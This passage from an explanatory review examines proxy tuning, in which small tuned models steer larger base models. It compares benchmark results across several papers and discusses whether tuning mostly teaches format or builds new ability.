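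GPT-3.5 also did surprisingly well without guidance. Liu and colleagues suggest that some answers were guessable, or that OpenAI had used more recent data in instruction tuning. They didn't train GPT-3.5 on the articles directly, so gap closed cannot be calculated. A control expert trained on as many unrelated recent articles would have helped show how much of the gain came from the specific facts.

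### Factual accuracy and helpfulness in longer answers

Mitchell and colleagues tested factual accuracy in ordinary written answers, where exact wording doesn't matter. One set of prompts, Anthropic Helpful-Harmless, consists mostly of everyday requests, such as for film recommendations or help with home maintenance. The other, ELI5, comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and includes harder questions about science and politics.

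For each model family, the researchers compared four ways of answering:

| Model | Scale of pretraining | Scale of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model | small | small |
| Up-scaled model | large | small |
| Down-scaled model | small | large |
| Large tuned model | large | large |

Up-scaling is the same as proxy tuning. Down-scaling starts with the small base model and adds the difference between a large tuned model and a large base model. It has little practical use, since anyone who can do this could run the large tuned model instead, but it helps show what larger-scale tuning contributes.

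The small models all had 7 billion parameters. The large base models were the original LLaMA with 65 billion, Llama 2 with 70 billion and Falcon with 180 billion. The tuned versions of the original LLaMA came from the Vicuna family, whose largest model had only 33 billion parameters. The large tuned model was therefore smaller than the large base model, which may make up-scaling look better than it should.

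GPT-4 graded the answers. For factual accuracy, it counted the errors in each response, and its prompt included a warning that eloquent responses can still contain many. For helpfulness, it estimated the probability that an extremely critical user would be completely satisfied, and its prompt included a reminder that longer responses aren't necessarily better. These instructions address known biases in language-model judges, although a judge may not follow them fully.

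Averaged over the three model families and both datasets, up-scaling's gain in factual accuracy was nearly 70% of the difference between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Up-scaling also improved helpfulness, but by less. Down-scaling improved helpfulness more than factual accuracy.

This scale is more demanding than "gap closed" because it starts from the tuned expert instead of the untuned base model, so a method gets no credit for turning an unresponsive base model into one that answers. The guided Llama-2-70b would score about 0.95 on TriviaQA if the target were the fully tuned model, but only 0.35 if it were the LoRA model. The guided 13B model would score 0.03 even with full tuning as the target. The figure of nearly 70% therefore describes large jumps in model size and long answers, and may not hold in other settings.

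Another weakness of counting errors, which TriviaQA doesn't share, is that a response can avoid errors by making fewer or vaguer claims. If up-scaling made the answers more cautious, that could explain some of the apparent gain in accuracy. Counting correct claims as well as false ones would help settle this.

### How reliable was GPT-4 as a fact-checker?

To check GPT-4's grading, Mitchell and colleagues generated 100 answers to ELI5 questions with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. They chose this model because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers. Paid annotators judged the same answers, and the researchers compared the annotators' judgments with GPT-4's on whether each answer contained any error.

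The 61% agreement is not much better than chance, since a grader that randomly marks half the answers wrong would agree with any other grader about 50% of the time. The researchers sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the 30 disagreements they checked, with a standard error of 7.8 points.

If that rate holds for all the disagreements, and both graders were right whenever they agreed, GPT-4 was right about 91% of the time and the annotators about 70%. These estimates are optimistic because both graders could miss the same error. The researchers also settled the disagreements themselves and had used GPT-4 to grade their own method. The check gives some reason to trust GPT-4 over hurried annotators, but a small difference in its error counts would still be weak evidence.

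### Where the larger model changes an answer

Mitchell and colleagues also compared the small tuned model's probabilities with the up-scaled model's at each token. Most were similar, but a few differed greatly. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, the larger base model shifted probability from 9 to 7 in the last digit of "25-27 calories". It later favoured "weight" over "fresh" in a list of factors affecting the count. The change to the number could affect accuracy, while the change of word mostly affects which factor is mentioned. One example can't show how often the larger model improves facts, but it does show that a few tokens can matter.

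Another experiment varied the small models while keeping the pretrained model fixed. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed their offsets:

λ · helpful offset + (1 − λ) · harmless offset

At λ = 1 the model gets only the helpful offset, and at λ = 0 only the harmless one. Intermediate values produced a smooth trade-off on the Anthropic prompts, as graded by GPT-4. Replacing the 7B base model with the 70B one allowed more helpful answers at the same rate of harmful responses, across the whole trade-off. The small models can therefore control how an assistant behaves, but the larger pretrained model also contributes to helpfulness, perhaps because factually correct answers are more useful.

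### When a weak expert overrides a better model

Guidance can also make factual answers worse. The 1.1B pair that helped Llama-2-13b so much on TriviaQA did the opposite on MMLU. Fan and colleagues report these scores:

| Benchmark | 13B base | 1.1B expert | Guided | Guided, adaptive α | Directly tuned 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.4 | 33.7 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| MMLU | 51.3 | 37.3 | 39.9 | 48.3 | 57.9 |

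On MMLU, guidance lowered the base model's score by more than 11 points. The base model already scored well above chance, so it had less to gain from learning the format. Hayase and colleagues started with a base model that scored close to chance on MMLU, and guidance from a pair of 1B models greatly improved its score.

MMLU's multiple-choice format may have added to the damage, because the offset acts directly on the choice of letter, as it does on TruthfulQA. When a model writes out a name instead, the small pair's offset may be about the same for each possible name, which leaves the choice to the large model.

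The adaptive version chooses a new α, the multiplier on the offset, for every token. It measures how far tuning moved the small model's probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, then looks for the α that moves the large model's probabilities by a similar amount. Matching the size of the change doesn't ensure that the change is in the right direction. The adaptive version recovered most of the loss on MMLU and added five points on TriviaQA, but it still scored three points below the unguided base model on MMLU.

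### Two correct models, one wrong answer

*Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* (2026) reports that proxy tuning can do worse than either the large model or the small tuned model alone when their pretrained knowledge differs significantly. The formula allows this even when both models are right.

Suppose A is the correct answer and B is wrong. The invented numbers below are each model's logit for A minus its logit for B, so a positive number means the model picks A.

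| Model | A minus B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Large base | +1.5 | A |
| Small base | +2.5 | A |
| Small expert | +0.5 | A |
| Guided model (1.5 + 0.5 − 2.5) | −0.5 | B |

The small base model chose A too often, and tuning corrected this by lowering A's logit by two relative to B's. The large model did not have this bias, so applying the same correction biases it against A and turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

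The paper addresses the problem by tuning the small model with guidance from a model of intermediate capability, without needing the large model during training. This improved accuracy by up to 5% over ordinary proxy tuning across language modelling, topic classification and question answering, though that doesn't necessarily mean it outperforms both models used alone.

### Training the expert with the large model in mind

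*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested four pairs of models on eleven datasets. Three are question-answering benchmarks, and the rest cover text classification and language inference. The table gives average accuracy, with full tuning for both tuned models.

| Small and large model | Large, before tuning | Small, tuned | Guided | Large, tuned | Gap closed |
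|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 55.9 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 88.6 | 89% |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 and v0.2 | 77.2 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 90.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | 84.9 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 92.6 | −11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 14B and 32B | 79.3 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 55% |

In every pair, the fully tuned small model had a higher average than the guided large one. When the small models were tuned with LoRA instead, the guided model's average was higher for Llama 2 and DeepSeek but still lower for Mistral and Qwen3. The Mistral result is weak evidence about scale, because its two models are the same size. Some of the models, including the Mistral and DeepSeek ones, had already had instruction or reasoning training, so they had less to learn about how to answer than a base model would.

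Guidance failed most clearly with Qwen3. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it lowered the untuned 14B model's score from 80.5% to 77.6%. Both the fully tuned 8B model (82.7%) and its LoRA version (80.0%) scored higher than the guided 14B model.

Xie and colleagues attribute such losses to training the expert without regard to how its logits will combine with the large model's. They compared ordinary proxy tuning with consistent proxy tuning, an earlier method that trains the expert so that the full sum, expert + large base − small base, gives the correct answer. If the large model already favours the right answer, this training changes the expert less.

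Training the expert differently raised the guided Qwen3 model's average from 84.0% to 91.8% and its CommonsenseQA score from 77.6% to 85.0%. The large model was the same and the formula for combining the logits hardly changed, so adding logits doesn't have to make this model worse.

Consistent proxy tuning needs the large model's output for every training example, which can be expensive when a company charges for access. Xie and colleagues instead query the large model on a small, varied selection of examples. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the remaining outputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. When a prediction is too uncertain, the method queries the large model. For Qwen3, this used 1.6% as many queries and averaged 92.1%, compared with 92.6% for direct tuning.

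Training the expert better helped Llama 2 much less on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. The 13B model scored 57.2% before tuning and 57.5% with ordinary guidance, a difference of one question. Consistent proxy tuning reached 59.9% and the version with fewer queries 61.2%, while direct tuning reached 74.9%. The fully tuned 7B model scored only 53.9%, so the expert could add little. Direct tuning may have used knowledge in the 13B model that guidance from a 7B expert couldn't elicit.

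## Separating style and format from ability

Many researchers think that a language model gains nearly all its ability in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it how to respond. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means the tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after making a good assistant by tuning a base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, a dataset they named LIMA. They wrote that alignment teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

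If this is right, proxy tuning should perform almost as well as direct tuning, because a small model can learn a response style about as well as a large one, and the offset only has to transfer that style. If tuning also builds ability, the small expert will probably learn a weaker version of that ability.

### How format can raise a score for correct answers

Format can help a model get the answer right, as well as help the grader find it. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing intermediate steps gives it more computation before it gives its final number. This may be why Llama-2-13b solved the problem about Janet's ducks only when guidance got it to write out the steps. A prompt to reason step by step can have a similar effect. The extra correct answers are real, but the model may already have been able to do every step without guidance.

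Reinforcement learning experiments show how much format alone can add to a benchmark score. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded a small Qwen maths model whenever the grader could extract an answer from its response, whether or not the answer was correct. The model's MATH500 score improved by about 29% and its average over several maths benchmarks by about 11%, though rewarding correct answers produced larger gains.

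*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) tracked this effect during training. For the first 15 steps, a reward for format raised scores as fast as a reward for correctness, and the paper attributes about 85% of the early improvement to format. After that, the model trained with the format reward barely improved, even after 100 steps. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared a format reward with a reward for the model's confidence in its answers. The confidence reward generally did better, but on some benchmarks it did no better or slightly worse.

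Qwen's maths models are unusually sensitive to the prompt template, so the exact shares may not hold for other models. Still, a large early rise followed by a plateau is what one would expect from a model learning a format.

### Training only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model reads text through a stack of layers, which produce a list of numbers, h, summarising what the model has computed so far. The output layer then turns h into logits by multiplying it by a matrix, W. The researchers kept all the earlier layers of the base model fixed and trained only an adjustment to this matrix:

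logits = (W + ΔW) · h

The new layer, ΔW, was trained to make the base model imitate the chat model by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities on the same text. The layer can favour "To find" over a heading when the model starts an answer, but it can't make the model compute anything new before that choice. However, the base model then reads those words and continues from them, so a change in wording can still affect what it works out later.

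The comparison includes two approaches that require fewer resources, a prompt with a few sample exchanges and tuning on the LIMA examples. An automatic classifier assigns the toxicity score, and the harmful column gives the share of responses to dangerous requests that received the highest harmfulness rating from a GPT judge.

| Llama 2 model | GSM | Toxicity score | Harmful | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
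|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 0.77 | 66% | 34 |
| 7B with prompt | 4.9 | 0.00 | 7% | 41 |
| 7B tuned on LIMA | 5.8 | 0.86 | 84% | 42 |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0% | 66 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 0.00 | 0% | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 0.85 | 80% | 23 |
| 13B with prompt | 17.7 | 0.00 | 5% | 50 |
| 13B tuned on LIMA | 11.4 | 0.91 | 82% | 51 |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6 | 0.00 | 0% | 55 |
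| 13B chat | 32.4 | 0.00 | 0% | 71 |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in toxicity and harmfulness. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results, in which guided Llama-2-13b gave toxic continuations to 0.1% of hateful prompts, compared with 70.4% for the base model. Declining to continue a list of insults takes little reasoning, and a prompt alone brought the toxicity score to zero.

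On GSM, the output layer recovered 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B. On TruthfulQA, it recovered 94% at 7B and 67% at 13B. The TruthfulQA test used 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The two-point difference at 7B is well within that margin, but the 16-point difference at 13B is probably real.

The maths results were weaker in other model families. Mistral 7B scored 22.4% before tuning and 44.0% after. A new output layer raised the base model's score to 27.7%, which recovered only 25% of the gain from tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new layer recovered 38%. Both base models started well above the Llama 2 models, which suggests that they could already present an answer and had less to gain from a change in style.

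Chen and colleagues also compared the models' predictions at each position in a response. The base and chat models differed most over the first ten or so tokens. The new output layer removed nearly all of the difference there, but a smaller share of it later in the response. The first tokens mostly determine how the answer is presented, while later tokens depend more on the steps needed to work it out.

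### Well laid out and wrong

In one GSM problem, Toula buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities and answered $203.

With the new output layer, the model began "To find the total cost", worked out each item on its own line and got all three right: $204, $160 and $330. It then added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model used almost the same layout and added correctly. When the researchers gave the base model the chat model's solution up to the total, it would still have written an 8 where the chat model wrote a 6.

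The restyled answer is much better than the original, although both score zero. Asking for the cost of each item was enough to get the base model to do multiplication it was already capable of. Chen and colleagues attribute the failed addition to a lack of deeper knowledge, since adding correctly requires the model to combine several earlier numbers.

In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The restyled model explained its method clearly but misunderstood the question. It overlooked "three times a week" and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

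In a third problem, restyling was enough. An alarm rings four times, then three times as many, then half as many as the second time. The base model added the wrong numbers and kept adding 2 until it reached 89. The restyled model worked through the three parts and reached 22, though it called the rings "seconds". (The paper lists the correct answer as 12, but 4 + 12 + 6 is 22.)

### Passing the restyling to a larger model

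The adjusted output layer works only with the model it was trained on, because another model's internal numbers have different meanings. To move the restyling between models, Chen and colleagues used logits as the input instead:

chat logits − base logits = M · (the base model's top logits)

The left-hand side is the logit offset from proxy tuning. This method trains a matrix, M, to estimate that offset from the base model's logits, which avoids running two small models at every step. Users can then attach M to a larger model with the same vocabulary.

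The researchers set all but the highest logits to zero before applying M. In a test on the toxicity prompts, predictions on the larger model became more accurate as they kept more logits, up to about 500, and less accurate beyond that. The low-ranked logits seem to be mostly noise that differs between models.

They trained M on the 7B pair and applied it to the 13B base model. The toxicity score fell to zero, GSM rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and TruthfulQA rose from 23% to 55%, the same as with the 13B model's own new output layer. On GSM, a prompt scored 17.7%, slightly higher than M, although the paper suggests that M could outperform simpler methods such as prompting.

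### Comparing restyling with proxy tuning on GSM

Chen et al. report the same GSM scores as Liu et al. for the 13B base and chat models. Both also grade the last number in the response, so their results can go in one table.

| What is added to Llama-2-13b | GSM | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.6 | 0% |
| Tuning on LIMA | 11.4 | 19% |
| Restyling from the 7B pair | 16.8 | 40% |
| Prompt with sample exchanges | 17.7 | 43% |
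| Its own new output layer | 22.6 | 62% |
| Proxy tuning with the 7B chat expert | 26.4 | 77% |
| Full chat tuning | 32.4 | 100% |

Proxy tuning raised the base model's score by 19.8 points, and the new output layer raised it by 16.0. So restyling alone can produce a gain about four-fifths as large. The remaining 3.8 points are about 50 of the 1,319 problems, a little more than chance would easily explain.

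This doesn't mean that four-fifths of proxy tuning's gain comes from restyling. The two methods may have solved different problems, and neither paper reports per-problem results. The output layer also had two advantages. It imitated the 13B chat model, which scores 32.4%, while proxy tuning used a 7B expert that scores 23.0%. It was also trained on 1,000 GSM questions, while the chat expert had no extra training for this comparison.

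It is also unclear whether a new output layer changes only style. In Llama 2 7B, this layer has about 131 million parameters. If the model's internal state already encodes the right answer, the new layer could learn to output it.

The comparison also uses the 13B model, where the guided model's own ability seems to matter less than it does at 70B. The guided 13B model beat its 7B expert by only 3.4 points, while the guided 70B model beat it by nine. No one has published an output-layer score for the 70B model.

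The TruthfulQA scores are not comparable in this way. Even the 13B base model scored 49.1% in Liu and colleagues' tests but 23% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which used only 100 of the questions and different graders. The output layer was also trained on the other 717 TruthfulQA questions, many of which are similar to the test questions.

### Evidence that tuning teaches more than manner

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They tuned Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for maths, code, instruction following and multi-step questions. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law, whereas it should have levelled off early if tuning taught only format.

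GPT-4o labelled the errors in Llama 3's wrong answers on GSM8K as format, reasoning or arithmetic errors, and one answer could have more than one type. Format errors levelled off after 100 training examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew to about 7,500.

This is good evidence that learning the format is only the first part of what tuning does, but weaker evidence about where the ability comes from. More examples may teach a model to reason, or may make it more reliable at using reasoning it learned in pretraining, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. They also report that reasoning errors track the total number of errors more closely than format errors do (r² of 0.98 against 0.93), but the comparison uses only four amounts of training data, so the difference means little.

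Another of their experiments compared two sets of 1,000 examples for tuning Llama 3 8B. The model scored 14.7% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA and 46.5% after tuning on maths problems. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the maths model's on 0.24%. It seems to have chosen conversational answers over correct ones. On multi-step questions, it did prefer the more accurate model, so judges don't always make this mistake.

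The study also tested new knowledge with 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. When the prompt included the relevant event, a version of the model that had first trained on older multi-step questions answered 71% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 34% for the base model.

Some of that difference probably comes from format. The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answer. General tuning on LIMA raised its score on the harder questions from 34% to 48%, which is more than a third of the total improvement. The other 23 points are harder to explain by format alone.

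A similar experiment could show whether a proxy-tuning offset passes on some of the expert's reasoning or mostly its format. Researchers could train maths experts on 100, 1,000 and 7,473 problems and use each to guide the same large model. If the guided score kept rising after the format errors had gone, the offset would be passing on some reasoning as well as format, whereas if it stopped rising at that point, the offset would mostly be passing on format.

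### Are reasoning models different?

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same distinction between style and ability in models that write long solutions. They took responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and checked how often smaller models would have produced the same next token. The smaller models differed mostly at words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", which seem stylistic.

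An ordinary chat model and its base model agree more as a response gets longer, because the text so far shows the base model what to do. With the reasoning model, however, disagreement fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose and settled at around 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

A simpler possible explanation is that the models may differ only in how they habitually open sentences. Most disagreements came at the start of a sentence, and a long response contains many sentences, so a model that keeps opening them with "wait" would keep disagreeing with one that doesn't. Model size is unlikely to explain the result, since a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout. This agreement is encouraging for proxy tuning, which relies on small and large models changing in similar ways.

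Several studies have tested whether these tokens matter by changing them. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model wrote about 96% of the tokens, and a version trained with reinforcement learning supplied the rest wherever the two models' top choices differed. The score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. The responses also became almost as long as the trained model's, so a few replaced tokens changed the whole solution. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports that the reverse swap, replacing a small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices, removed the trained model's advantage.

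*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that correcting 1.0 to 4.1% of tokens reproduces the trained model's score exactly. The scores match because the experiment used no random sampling and replaced every token on which the models before and after training disagreed, which recreated the trained model's response. The control is more informative, since replacing the same tokens with random plausible alternatives gave no improvement, so the improvement depends on which replacement tokens are chosen.

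Changing a few tokens can change more than style, because choosing the right method may take a single word but a good deal of ability. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model replaced about 8% of the tokens written by a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, and the pair recovered most of the larger model's performance. The larger model made the most important decisions, so the result doesn't show that the small model already had the ability.

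The training method may also affect what an expert passes on to the model it guides. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed the ranking of only a few tokens, mostly ones related to the task. Training on written solutions changed many more, including irrelevant ones. An expert trained on written solutions may therefore pass on more incidental habits along with its reasoning.

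### Tests from 2026

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from vague definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". They ask instead how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. Such a program can contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's weights. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes many difficult tasks possible with a very short program.

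Three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The best programs this short mostly used compressed prompts with instructions or worked examples. So little information could hardly teach a model arithmetic, so this is strong evidence that Olmo 3 already had the ability.

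Their definition also lets them answer Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program may reach a good score even though a slightly better score takes far more information, so steady improvement with more data doesn't refute the hypothesis. The answer is fair, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than the original claim that tuning teaches only format.

They also repeated the output-layer method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. It scored far below other methods while needing a longer program, and they see no reason to count only this kind of change as superficial. If they are right, the 38% of the GSM gain that the output layer did not recover in Llama-2-13b is not a measure of new ability, because a different small change might have recovered more.

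Some of their results don't favour the hypothesis. The best score they could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4% on GSM8K, while the version with its developers' full tuning reached 82.8%. That tuning included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers can also never be sure they have found the shortest program, so there may be a better way to use the pretrained model.

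Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked instead whether tuning changes what a model represents internally or how it turns that into an answer. One test used true and false statements, some with negations. Simple classifiers could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's internal states, but several base models still gave poor answers. Tuning largely corrected those answers. On another task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text, tuning made the answers worse on average, although the models' internal states still separated the two well.

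These results mostly support the idea that tuning changes how a model uses what it already represents. But when Laubrock combined layers from tuned and untuned versions of a model, the effect on the authorship task came from the early layers, and the effect on negated statements came from the middle layers. An experiment that trains only the output layer would miss such changes.

This also suggests a third explanation for proxy tuning's gains on TruthfulQA, besides caution and preserved knowledge. The large base model may represent the truth but not output it, and the offset may correct that.

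### A control for each category

Fairly simple controls could settle most of these questions. The most useful is a few-shot base model, because any gain over it can't come just from learning to answer. Fei and colleagues used a prompt that comes close to this control, but its sample exchanges were general, not worked examples of each task.

Format-tolerant scoring gives credit for a correct answer even if it is in an unexpected form. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an example in the grading program for Qwen2.5-Math. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the program fails to extract a letter in the usual way, it looks for one in the response text. A rule like this can pick up a letter that isn't the model's answer, so people should check a sample of the results.

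Style-controlled judging compares responses as if they had the same length and formatting. Refusal-aware truth scoring gives credit only to answers that state a correct fact. An evaluation should apply each control in the same way to the base model, the expert, the guided model and the directly tuned model.

| Category | Control | Has anyone run it with guided models? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | Style-controlled judging | Partly. Hayase and colleagues corrected for length but not formatting or tone. |
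| Open-ended instructions | Base model with sample answers in its prompt | Partly. Fei and colleagues compared it with nudging but not proxy tuning. |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | Refusal-aware truth scoring | Partly. The Llama 2 scores require answers to be informative, but vague or hedged answers can still pass. |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Options matched for length, negation and hedging | No |
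| Maths | Few-shot base | Yes, for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. Not for the main Llama 2 results. |
| Maths | Format-tolerant scoring | No. The main Llama 2 results count only the last number. |
| Maths | Base model with a new output layer | Yes, for Llama-2-13b, but in a separate study. Not at 70B. |
| Code | Few-shot base, with stray text removed before testing | Partly. The Llama 2 tests removed some stray lines but used no worked examples. |
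| Factual questions, written answers | Few-shot base and format-tolerant scoring | No. The TriviaQA results use exact match and no worked examples. |
| Factual questions, multiple choice | Few-shot base | Partly. Fei and colleagues used general sample exchanges on MMLU. |
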